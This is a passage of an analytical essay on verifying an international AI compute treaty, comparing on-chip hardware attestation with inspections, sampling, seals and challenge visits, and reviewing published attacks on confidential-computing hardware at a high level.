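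Inspectors could make some forbidden computations impractical in advance, though it is harder to say how much they could find out about computations that have already happened. Training a large model on thousands of chips requires the chips to exchange far more data than answering text queries does. Inspectors could therefore have the owner arrange the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. They would use cameras and visits to confirm that nobody had changed the cables, and would not have to read any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need verification soon. However, it would obstruct some legitimate work, such as generating video, and better methods of distributed training might get around it.

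Under Article VII, the owner would have to switch the chips off if the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate verification, decided that none of these methods gave it sufficient assurance about how someone was using them. Inspectors or approved devices would then keep checking that the chips stay off.

It is much easier to verify that a chip is off than to verify what it is computing. Inspectors can look at the unplugged machines, and Scher and Thiergart mention the extreme case of chips stacked on a table instead of in server racks. An electricity meter may be enough to show that chips are off, because 10,000 running H100s draw about 13 megawatts, and detecting that load does not require a sophisticated classifier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, however, that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other workloads such as climate simulation,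 and that nobody has published false positive rates for using them to detect training.

This fallback makes the substitution argument plausible for known chips, because inspectors can always verify one state of a chip, however poor the monitoring technology. The rule also gives owners a reason to cooperate, since an owner who refuses access loses the use of the chips.

A shutdown could severely disrupt companies and public services, which may depend on the chips. Scher and Thiergart treat it as a measure for emergencies or transitions. It would also require constant supervision, because someone could restart an idle cluster. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which would give other governments more time to react to a breakout. They decided against it because they think governments can track chips and verify their use well enough to keep benefiting from them.

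### Why random visits stop at the register

Random visits protect declared sites because inspectors can sample from a list, but they cannot sample a chip that was never on it. If a state declares 100,000 chips honestly and hides another 5,000 in a warehouse, none of the declared chips is missing, so *f* is zero. The formula gives a detection probability of zero, no matter how many chips the inspectors check.

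Inspectors need a challenge inspection to reach the warehouse, and the draft treaty requires credible information about dangerous AI activities for one. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would mostly be the ones to find the right building, and governments would have to offer the whistleblowers asylum. A suspicious government could also ask for an explanation before requesting a visit. The other government would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days.

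A visit can answer questions that satellites and electricity records leave open. For example, an aluminum smelter uses about as much power as a large data center, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none has been converted into one. Inspectors could tell immediately, because server racks and cooling equipment look nothing like a smelter. The limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country might not cover every such plant in a large country, unless some visits counted as part of the initial search for chips.

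Inspections become less useful as clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for finding and confirming clusters of 100 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful at 16, which is two ordinary eight-chip servers. Large clusters, however, can pass the limit before inspectors arrive. If the accused state used its full five days to answer and another day to open the site, 5,000 H100s would have had time to do so. A thousand would need almost 12 days, so a challenge inspection of a cluster of about that size might stop the violation as well as expose it.

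### Labor, gaps and political cost

Sampling could address the obvious objection that inspections take too many people. Suppose it takes two minutes to find a chip and check its identity. One inspector could check a sample of 300 chips in ten hours, whereas a full count of 100,000 would keep 20 inspectors busy for about four working weeks. Full counts would therefore be rare, perhaps one when a site enters the scheme and another after a suspicious event.

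Permanent staffing would cost more, but the number of inspectors needed is not unreasonable. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which is enough to run roughly 7,700 H100s. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. At the same rate, 500 data centers would need 1,000 inspectors, or perhaps 5,000 if two had to be on duty at all hours. There are certainly more large data centers now, though many contain few AI chips. Equipment can also do some of the work. The IAEA says it uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. The labor objection is stronger against the draft treaty's 16-chip threshold, which would cover a great many small owners. This is partly why Scher and colleagues want to move small clusters into shared facilities.

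Gaps between visits are a more serious weakness. A thousand H100s could exceed the draft treaty's limit in about 12 days, well within the time between monthly visits. The standard solution is to install cameras and monitored gates, which largely prevent chips from being removed unnoticed but do much less to prevent them from running something forbidden on site. To prevent that, the inspecting party needs restricted network connections, a way to check what the chips are running, or control of the chips' power.

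Inspections still rely on some trusted devices, since a state could also tamper with cameras, seals and network equipment. Their advantage is that they replace a very complicated device, which the inspected state owns and may have helped to make, with simpler ones that the inspecting party can supply and come back to examine. But if a camera fails for a week, inspectors are left with the same gap as before, and they would probably have to recount the chips or have them switched off until they could.

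Scher and Thiergart themselves stress the political objection to inspections. Inspectors would need regular access to some of the most valuable buildings in a rival's territory, and governments have often resisted much less intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues try to reduce the burden by leaving large data centers in place and in private hands, and by limiting what inspectors may report. They would also let countries that join the treaty keep using AI chips under supervision, while denying chips to countries that stay out.

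The draft makes a further concession for military and intelligence sites, where foreign inspectors could have less physical access and automated monitoring could play a larger role. This is sensible diplomacy, but it weakens the case that inspections can replace trusted hardware. A rival would most expect cheating at some of these sites, and there the draft would rely on the same kind of technology that inspectors were supposed to make unnecessary.

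Whether inspections can stand in for trusted hardware depends largely on whether time or political will is scarcer. Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but worldwide. Governments that alarmed could open their data centers within months, but they could not produce a thoroughly tested new chip that quickly. Without such alarm, this kind of inspection regime may be no more available than the hardware.

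However, even a government that hoped hardware would eventually replace inspectors would probably have to admit them first, because someone would have to find and reach existing chips to fit the new hardware. Scher and colleagues expect secure mechanisms to need another two to five years of development. They think adding them to existing chips could then take only one or two years, provided that governments are already tracking those chips.

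## The case for using both, because each fails alone

Most researchers who have drafted verification plans for AI want hardware checks and inspections together. Wasil and colleagues explain why with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which every method has holes but a cheat has to get past all the methods. A state can hide a data center from satellites by building it underground, but the building still draws power. Similarly, inspectors inside a declared data center can count the chips, but Wasil and colleagues think the inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect a forbidden training run. Those logs are only as reliable as the hardware that keeps them, so someone has to check the hardware.

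This leaves plenty to disagree about, including whether a regime needs challenge inspections or only routine ones.

### What eight proposals include

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals for verifying or enforcing an AI agreement and found challenge inspections in six and on-chip verification in four. All four proposals with on-chip verification also include challenge inspections, so none offers on-chip verification as a replacement for them. The two proposals without challenge inspections, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, also lack on-chip verification, though both include kill switches.

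These counts depend on how Koopmanschap and Barten defined their categories. Their entries for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues match its text, which includes both measures. But they mark the proposal by Wasil and colleagues as having no on-chip verification, even though it describes firmware that would automatically report forbidden uses of a chip. Counting that firmware would raise the total from four to five. If kill switches and firmware licenses also counted, all eight proposals would include some control built into the hardware.

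A mark in the table also shows little about how much a proposal relies on a measure. Baker and colleagues have a mark for challenge inspections, but they treat inspections for undeclared clusters as a minor supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten list challenge inspections as a way to control monitored facilities, not as a way to deal with hidden ones, where the right to enter a suspected site adds most.

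### Six layers, with challenge inspections outside them

Baker and colleagues organize verification into six layers. A layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully developed, could verify an agreement without help from the other layers:

1. Security features in AI chips, which sign records of what each chip has done.
2. Network taps, which log a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that the inspecting party can compare it with the declared work.
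3. Analog sensors, which measure things like power use and temperature. The inspecting party combines these readings with reruns of declared work on trusted computers.
4. Whistleblower programs, with financial rewards and regular meetings in person, so that a state cannot easily cut its employees off from the inspecting party.
5. Interviews, in which staff might reveal a violation by accident.
6. National intelligence, including spies and intercepted communications.

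Each layer needs a way to deal with undeclared clusters. The chip layer relies on compliance-locked chips, which would be useless in a secret building. For the two layers that use external devices, Baker and colleagues suggest either locked server enclosures or a verified chain of custody, in which the inspecting party tracks random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. The other three layers rely on people who know about the cluster.

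Baker and colleagues list inspections for undeclared clusters only among 15 supplementary measures, which they consider too narrow or too easy to evade to form part of a layer. Inspectors would have to use satellite images and public records to decide where to go, which would be difficult if a site were underwater or otherwise well hidden. A developer could also spread its training over many small clusters, though chain of custody and whistleblowers might still expose the violation.

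This is a good argument against relying on inspectors to find hidden sites, but a weaker one against the right to visit them. If a whistleblower names a warehouse, the inspecting party still needs to check the allegation. Baker and colleagues seem to allow for such visits. When evidence is ambiguous, they suggest asking for clarification, then carrying out "focused investigations", demanding more intrusive checks, or having a cluster paused. Investigating a warehouse would presumably require going there.

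The layers Baker and colleagues propose also need many routine inspectors to confirm that sampled chips are where their owners say they are and to check tamper-evident enclosures for damage. Their proposal therefore relies less on challenge inspections but still requires visits.

In a RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues describe a framework for what verification could eventually look like. The paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the framework's three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

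### Designs that put monitoring first

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that methods relying on people are too unreliable, and pose too many security problems, to verify an agreement on their own. They would still use these methods as a parallel check, partly because governments could set them up quickly.

The design relies mostly on hardware that both sides have inspected. As the declared chips run, this hardware produces cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from data, which lets the inspected state prove later that it has not changed the data, without revealing the data now. The inspecting party then picks some of the records to check, and the inspected state supplies the full data for them to a neutral data center that both sides have built and secured. Computers there confirm that the data match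 the commitments, test the data against the rules and release only the result. Because the inspecting party chooses the records after the commitments are made, the state cannot remove evidence of violations from the selected records beforehand.

The commitments could come from security features already present in some AI chips, or from new devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think governments might run both versions in parallel. Either way, both sides would inspect all the hardware at the start and then monitor it continuously. Satellites and intelligence agencies would limit how much a state could leave out of its declarations.

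Harack and colleagues also suggest research into data centers built in containers, which the other side could verify before a military moved them to a secret location. After that, nearly all the checking would have to be done through hardware, because inspectors would not know where the containers were. These containers would also complicate challenge inspections, since finding a hidden cluster of AI chips would no longer prove a violation. Inspectors would have to establish whether they had found an approved container or an illegal cluster.

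*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) gives inspections a more formal role. Based on a study of past arms control treaties, it proposes a new international organization that would mainly do continuous monitoring, with on-site inspection as the backstop. An anomaly or a request from a member state could prompt a visit, and the most important facilities would also get routine ones. The proposal is a short article that came out of a two-day workshop, so it leaves most details open.

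The proposed monitoring network would use data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, as well as voluntary reports from facilities. This is much broader than relying on chips to report on themselves, and it might detect an undeclared site that chip reports would miss. But the inspected state would presumably supply much of the grid data, and it could leave that site out.

### Three ways to misuse 10,000 chips

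Suppose a state has declared a site with 100,000 H100s and wants 10,000 chips for a forbidden training run. At half their peak speed, the 10,000 chips would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under two and a half days. The state could use chips it never registered, tamper with chips at the declared site so that they sign false reports, or move chips out of the site.

In the table, "hardware alone" means that chips and attached devices report continuously but no inspectors visit. "Inspections alone" means monthly routine visits and the right to demand challenge inspections, with no reports from the hardware. In every column, governments also have their satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

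| Violation | Hardware alone | Inspections alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 10,000 never-registered chips in a hidden site | Misses them, because they send no reports and all the registered chips are accounted for | Catch them only if a tip identifies the building | Little better than inspections alone |
| (b) 10,000 tampered chips in a declared site | Misses them if the false reports are consistent with the readings of separate sensors | Find the right number of chips, and catch the tampering only if they examine the chips and recognize it | Good chance of catching them if sensor data narrow the search |
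| (c) 10,000 chips moved out of a declared site | Shows quickly that chips are silent or in the wrong place, unless the state has copied their keys | Almost certainly find the gap, but perhaps weeks late | Very likely to catch the loss quickly, though finding the chips may take a tip |

Combining hardware verification with inspections works best for detecting moved chips. Location verification might miss a move across town, but 10,000 chips would stop responding when somebody unplugged them. The owner could hardly blame ordinary faults, because at the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 100,000 chips would take about 22 years to lose 10,000. The owner could still blame a fire or a failed network switch, and an inspection is the simplest way to check that explanation.

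Inspectors without hardware reports would easily notice the loss once they arrived. If 10% of the chips were missing, a random check of only 30 would have a 96% chance of finding a gap. But the next monthly visit would be two weeks away on average, which is far too late if the chips can break the limit in two and a half days. If the state has copied the chips' keys, the hardware reports look normal, but inspectors who count the real chips discover the theft.

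Tampered chips are harder to detect because every chip is where it should be. Inspectors would have to examine individual chips, and Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, at least without destroying it.

Suppose inspectors recognize half of the tampered chips they examine. Since 10% of the chips at the site are tampered, each examination has a 5% chance of exposing the violation, and inspectors would need 59 examinations for a 95% chance of success. If power sensors point to a group of 20,000 chips that includes all the tampered ones, each examination of a chip from that group has a 25% chance of success, and 11 are enough. Destroying 11 chips at about $30,000 each would be a small cost for exposing a violation. If the state has matched its false reports to the power readings, the sensors do not help and inspectors need 59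 examinations again.

Combining the two approaches helps least with chips that were never registered, since neither chip reports nor routine visits cover them. To find these chips, inspectors need a tip that leads to a challenge inspection, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out the existence of a concealed site of this size. Hardware helps a little once inspectors are inside, because they can check the chips against the registry to see whether someone diverted them from a declared site.

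Harack and colleagues identify a more indirect benefit. The supply of chips is finite, so the more chips a state can account for, the fewer it can have hidden. They add that this accounting would be misleading if a state had produced chips in secret. It would also miss any older chips that were never counted.

Good hardware checks might even increase the need for challenge inspections. A state that expects to be caught if it tampers with or moves registered chips has more reason to seek unregistered ones, as long as enough are available.

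### How data and visits support each other

Inspectors can use anomalies in the data to decide where to go. Wasil and colleagues would let automatic signals from chips trigger a visit to the data center. In the case of the moved chips, inspectors could go straight to the racks that had stopped reporting, instead of sampling the whole site, and would soon see whether those racks were empty.

Such data may also be easier to act on than secret intelligence. Harack and colleagues point out that a government may keep quiet about a violation because the evidence would reveal its spies or technical abilities. Readings from devices that both sides agreed to install don't create this problem.

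A state still has to request the inspection, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states have historically not done so when the violator had a powerful patron. They propose that anomalies in computing data trigger challenge inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The main weakness of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is that the United States and China can each veto an inspection of itself. Automatic triggers would avoid this only if neither country could veto them.

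Automatic triggers would have to be very accurate. If a country had 500 monitored sites and the system assessed each one monthly, it would make 6,000 assessments a year. A false alarm rate of 1% would produce 60 needless visits, three times the number of challenge inspections the draft treaty allows in any party's territory. The rate would have to be below one in 300 to stay within that allowance, even if no one were cheating. Less sensitive triggers would cause fewer false alarms but would also miss more cheating. A state might also provoke false alarms on purpose, to use up the allowed inspections or to get everyone used to ignoring the alarms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list calibration among the problems still to be solved.

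Visits, in turn, help the inspecting party judge whether to believe the data. A compromised device can report that it is working properly, so its own reports cannot restore confidence in it. Inspectors can look for broken seals, compare a chip's actual location with its reported one, and take a few devices away for examination. If they find nothing wrong, the inspecting party has a reason to trust the devices until the next visit.

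If inspectors find that someone has opened a device's enclosure, they also have to reconsider the data the device has produced since they last examined it. Suppose that was 90 days ago and the affected devices monitor 10,000 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, those chips could have done 38 times as much computing as the draft treaty's limit. Other evidence might show that they stayed within the limit, but the inspecting party could no longer rely on the devices' data to show it. The less often inspectors examine the devices, the more computing a single broken seal can put in doubt.

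This argument is stronger for routine visits to declared sites than for challenge inspections, because inspectors could schedule an examination months ahead if the seals were reliable.

### Whether the layers fail independently

Several layers protect much better than one only if no single trick defeats them all. Suppose three layers each catch 80% of violations. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss a violation is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the chance of detection is 99.2%. If there is also a 10% chance that the state has found a way around all of them at once, the chance of detection falls to about 89%, and adding more layers with the same weakness could never raise it above 90%.

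Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", but they also identify several ways in which one development could weaken more than one layer:

- Whistleblower programs and interviews depend on how many people know about a violation, and so does much intelligence work. The technical paper on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff. If AI systems take over most AI research, a much smaller and more carefully chosen team might be enough.
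- Training on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, if it became practical, would undermine all the layers that monitor AI chips. Baker and colleagues expect such a project to need many accomplices, so methods that rely on people might still work.
- Compliance-locked chips work as a check on hidden clusters only after governments have found the factories, and perhaps the older clusters too. That search would probably depend on satellites and informants, which the other layers also use.

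The two versions of the design by Harack and colleagues use different hardware to produce the commitments, but both rely on the same kind of neutral data center to check them. If a state secretly gained control of that data center, it could falsify the results of both.

Both methods can also fail together for political reasons. A state that turned against an agreement could expel the inspectors and disconnect the monitoring devices on the same day, leaving other governments with little but their own intelligence. Those governments would at least know about the break, and Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear inspections.

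Connections between layers can also make cheating harder. To install a secret flaw in a chip, a state might have to change the design at the factory. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally learn of such a change, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Each of those people would be a potential whistleblower. Hiding a data center underwater could also create potential whistleblowers, since few companies know how to build one.

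Hardware checks and inspections seem to fail for different reasons when a state tampers with declared chips or moves them. If the state copies a missing chip's key, an inspector can still see that the chip is gone from its rack, and sensors keep working between visits. But when never-registered chips are kept at a hidden site, both methods fail because the inspecting side doesn't know the chips exist. Whistleblowers and spies offer more independent evidence there, which supports the weight that Baker and colleagues put on them. However, the accused state can deny what an informant says, and unless the intelligence is very good, the other side would need a visit to settle the matter.

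## Whether a chip's own evidence can be trusted when a state controls the chip

The first disagreement is about chips that everyone knows exist. People who want hardware to replace inspectors expect a chip's signed reports to stay reliable even if the government that owns the chip tries to fake them, while people who prefer inspectors doubt this, at least for now. Commercial experience is a poor guide because a cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers. A government that wants to cheat on a treaty does have a reason, and it also has the chips, the building, a large budget and sometimes the chip factory.

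### What has to be true

A signed report binds a state only under these conditions:

- Nobody outside the chip has a copy of its signing key, including the company that put it there.
- The design contains no hidden function that reveals the key or disables the reporting.
- The factory built that design and nothing else.
- Nobody has interfered with the chip, or with the machine around it, since it left the factory.

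*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) is a primer on the confidential computing feature in AMD's server processors, which hides a program and its data from the company running the machine and produces a signed statement of what is loaded. Commercial customers who rely on this feature have to trust AMD, and they have to trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the chip. The second assumption is a problem under a treaty, because the host is the party under suspicion.

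The number of conditions in doubt depends on who is inspecting whom. American inspectors checking Nvidia chips in China would worry mainly about stolen keys and physical interference, since an American company designed the chips and a Taiwanese one made them. Chinese inspectors checking Nvidia chips in Texas would also have to doubt the design and the factory, as would Americans checking Huawei's chips in China. A treaty that binds both sides needs evidence that inspectors can trust in the last two cases too.

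Baker and colleagues work through some less obvious problems that an untrusted designer causes. The designer normally has the authority to approve firmware, so it could approve a malicious update. Baker and colleagues suggest transferring that authority to the inspecting party. Firmware also measures itself when the chip starts, so malicious firmware might report the fingerprint of the legitimate version. To rule this out, inspectors may have to take a chip apart and examine the memory that holds its first start-up instructions. A designer could also understate the chip's speed, which would let undeclared work fit within the declared hours.

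### The record so far

Hardware security has a mixed record even against attackers with small budgets. One expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever researchers had got hold of a hardware security module, a component built only to protect secrets, they had broken its guarantees. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. Intel has also reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. (A root of trust is the part of a chip on which its other security features depend.) The count is hard to interpret because it depends on how closely people examine the products, but it shows that researchers are still finding many vulnerabilities. Some protections have improved. Breaking the start-up protection of an iPhone was common ten years ago, but publicly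 known methods now work only on phones whose software is years out of date.

Chip companies also neglect some precautions that security experts recommend. Baker and colleagues found that the companies rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and rarely pay more than $100,000 for reports of even critical hardware flaws. Nvidia's AI chips have no dedicated security module and instead use a processor that also performs other functions. This is partly due to commercial pressure, since security features can slow a chip or delay its release. One expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade companies to accept these drawbacks.

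Better practice could fix those problems, but a treaty creates others. The inspecting party may not trust the supplier, and the inspected state controls the room where the chips run. Flaws in the silicon also usually can't be fixed without replacing the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s, about the number of data center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues conclude that on-chip mechanisms will probably have irreparable flaws unless governments make a major effort. They acknowledge that existing mechanisms might turn out to be secure enough.

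Later events make that last possibility look less likely. In October 2025, university researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could obtain secret signing keys from Intel's and AMD's newest confidential computing products. SecurityWeek reported that this also broke attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on those products. Anyone holding the keys can forge a report, so the attack defeats the guarantee a treaty would need most. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report full of nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs*.

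Intel (2025) replied that its products' protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix. This is a defensible answer to a commercial customer. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on limiting the damage from such attacks, argues that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic as of 2026. It also argues that machines in tightly guarded data centers resist physical attacks better, but under a treaty the guards would work for the inspected state.

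*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a second break, which used only software and required no physical access. Researchers extracted the secret from which an older AMD server processor derives its attestation keys. Anyone with that secret could sign a report that the chip's firmware is up to date when it is not.

Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a violation many times more expensive, for instance by making a forbidden training run take 100 times as long. The equipment for the 2025 break would add only 0.4% to the cost of a thousand H100s, even if a state bought a separate $1,000 set for every server. The chips cost about $30 million and fill 125 ordinary servers, so the sets would cost $125,000 in total.

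Still, the makers of these commercial products never promised to protect them from their physical owners. The breaks are strong evidence that a state could defeat the attestation available today, but weaker evidence that it could defeat hardware designed to resist it.

### What existed by December 2026

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away. Two years later, the public record contains useful commercial tools but nothing that clearly meets their standard.

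Location verification has advanced the most. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it had been successfully demonstrated on H100s by September 2025. Nvidia then built a location check into Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring its data center chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool has been generally available since May 2026. The owner installs an open-source program that sends readings from the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. The tool can cryptographically attest to the identity and configuration of chips from Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not of chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

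On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its location verification tool, but gave no start date. The tool by then covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That equals about 2.5% of the data center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research center CSET that the tool can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best.

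Nvidia will also send people to customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. So although Nvidia designed the chips, wrote the software and runs the servers, it does not plan to rely on remote reports alone, even against smugglers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce any of this. These are a company's export checks, and a government verifying compliance with a treaty might choose differently, but it would face a more capable opponent than smugglers.

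Other functions have had some practical use. The UK AI Security Institute used existing confidential computing products in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test models without exposing confidential information. Everyone involved wanted the pilot to work, so it demonstrated convenience and privacy more than resistance to cheating.

Protection against a state is much less advanced. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists robust anti-tamper techniques, potentially against attackers "up to and including state-level actors", among the open challenges. Work on tamper-proof enclosures for AI chips has continued in 2026, but there seems to be no public test of one against an attacker with a state's resources. Limited funding may be part of the reason. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million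 in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms from a 2025 program. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions on getting around such mechanisms.

The estimate of "at least two years" was a lower limit, so it still stands. Scher and Thiergart expect that even if a company finished a secure design tomorrow, it would take more than a year of production for the new chips to make up a large share of the chips in use.

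### What people on site can add

The 2025 break required someone to open a server and install equipment in it. A seal on the server would show that it had been opened, and a camera might show who opened it. These modest tools address a weakness that Intel and AMD have declined to fix. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending attestation to a whole data center and combining it with tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

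Seals and cameras cannot undo tampering that happened before inspectors installed them. If the state copied a chip's key last year, it can keep forging the chip's reports without breaking a seal applied this year. The inspecting party therefore needs keys that the state has not copied. It could revoke the old keys and, once the seals are in place, have the chips generate new ones while both sides watch. This would make previously stolen keys useless, but it would not help if a flaw in the chip leaks the new keys too.

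Someone also has to inspect the seals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governments should aim for tamper-evident hardware, "analogous to IAEA verification", because absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong standard. If that is right, the hardware depends on repeated visits, and the remaining question is how many to make. Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance, but as a supplement to its inspections.

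Finding a flaw inside the chip requires a laboratory. Technicians can remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and compare the result with the design. Chip companies already do this to investigate faults and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometers wide, so Baker and colleagues suggest examining only the parts that matter for security.

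The technicians would need the true design to compare the chips against, and the designer might not want to share it. Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs, so disclosure may do less harm than it seems. Even with the design, the technicians would have to judge whether it contains a deliberate weakness. If every chip has the same weakness, comparing them with one another could not reveal it.

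### Sampling with an imperfect test

No laboratory test will catch every altered chip, and the number of chips that inspectors must examine rises accordingly. Say that 1% of the chips at a site have been altered, and the test spots 30% of the altered chips it is used on. Each examination then has only a 0.3% chance of exposing the cheating, so the inspecting party needs about 1,000 for 95% confidence, compared with 300 for a perfect test. The same calculation gives these approximate numbers for other cases:

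| Share of chips altered | Test spots 90% | Test spots 30% |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2 | 9 |
| 10% | 32 | 99 |
| 1% | 330 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,300 | 10,000 |

A flaw in the shared design appears in every chip, so thoroughly examining a handful might be enough to find it, provided the test can recognize it. That is encouraging for the condition that seems hardest to check. Alterations to a few chips are much harder to find. If 1% of the chips were altered at a site with 100,000 H100s, those 1,000 chips could pass the draft treaty's limit in about 12 days. If the test destroys the chips, 1,000 examinations would cost $30 million and use up 1% of the site. Searching for 100 altered chips would cost $300 million and use up a tenth of the site, which no owner would accept as routine practice.

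Baker and colleagues suggest that laboratories could save time by examining a different layer on each of several copies of a chip. This should work well for a flaw in the design that all the copies share, but it works badly when only 1% of the chips are altered, because technicians would have to pick an altered chip and also examine the layer that shows the change. If a chip has 100 layers and the change is visible in only one, the chance of finding it in an altered chip is a hundredth of what it would be if they examined every layer.

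These numbers hold only if the test's failures are independent, so that an alteration missed in one chip may still be caught in the next. That may be too optimistic. For example, there might be a 50% chance that the test spots 60% of altered chips and a 50% chance that the state has found an alteration the test cannot detect. The test would still spot 30% on average, but 1,000 examinations would succeed only about half the time. More examinations of the same kind would hardly help, so inspectors would need a different kind of test.

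The test could also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one genuine chip in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 chips would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one false accusation, even at an honest site. The inspecting party would need a slower, more reliable examination for chips that fail the first test, and an agreement on who carries it out.

### Putting the evidence in a separate device

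Many of these difficulties arise because the same chip does the work and produces the evidence about it. Improving the evidence means changing, delaying or replacing an expensive product optimized for speed. Baker and colleagues' six layers include network taps and power sensors, which avoid this problem by monitoring the chips from outside.

A separate device can come from a supplier the inspecting party trusts. It can be simple, since it doesn't need to be fast at AI work, and governments can replace a bad one without scrapping the chip next to it. It is also cheaper to take apart. If each device cost $1,000, the 1,000 laboratory examinations would use up $1 million of hardware instead of $30 million. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a secure processor attached beside existing chips might take one to two years to develop, plus a year to manufacture and install.

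But if the inspecting party supplies the device, the inspected state has reason to fear that it contains tools for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design, oversee its manufacture, and dismantle a random sample of the devices. They would also restrict what the installed devices can transmit, often by keeping them off the internet.

Two proposals try to reduce how much anyone has to trust the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps produce commitments to the traffic, which an auditor can later check against the original data, much as in the design by Harack and colleagues. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute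 verification* describes a system that operators could add to existing AI hardware and could in principle build from off-the-shelf parts. It would not require deep inspection of the chips, but guards and inspectors would have to make sure that the devices are wired correctly.

This trade seems to favor the inspecting party, because an extra cable in a building is much easier to find than an extra circuit among the 80 billion transistors of an H100. But the method depends even more on physical access, because one untapped cable could carry the data the state wants to hide.

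Separate devices have technical limits too. The fastest connections, between individual chips, are hard to tap without redesigning proprietary hardware. Even a tap on a slower link could fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it would have to keep only a random sample of the data. Power sensors have a margin of error, so they could miss a small violation. The security component that the graduate student broke in 2020 was also a dedicated security product, so making a device simple and specialized helps but doesn't guarantee that it is secure.

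### What would justify fewer visits

The most persuasive evidence would come from serious, well-funded attempts to break the hardware. Baker and colleagues recommend having the best available attackers test a device, perhaps in an international competition or with help from intelligence agencies, before manufacturing it in quantity. The attackers should have the resources a state would have, including many devices, the full design, a good laboratory and plenty of time. If several such teams failed after a year, that would be much stronger evidence than a certificate. Some states might keep a successful attack secret for later use, so the teams would need to come from both sides, and the rewards would need to be well above today's $100,000.

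Governments should also measure how often their own inspectors detect altered chips. The 30% detection rate used above is an assumption, and planning a sample requires a measured rate. The inspecting party could mix altered chips with genuine ones, without telling the examiners which are which, and count how many of the altered chips they find. Different teams should prepare the altered chips, since a test that finds one kind of alteration may miss another.

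A clean inspection record would provide some assurance, but it would be limited. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 chips from a site and find nothing wrong. With a perfect test, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the site's chips had been altered. With a test that detects only 30% of altered chips, that upper limit rises to about 1%, or 1,000 chips at a site with 100,000. Raising the detection rate to 90% would help about as much as examining three times as many chips, and would destroy far fewer of them.

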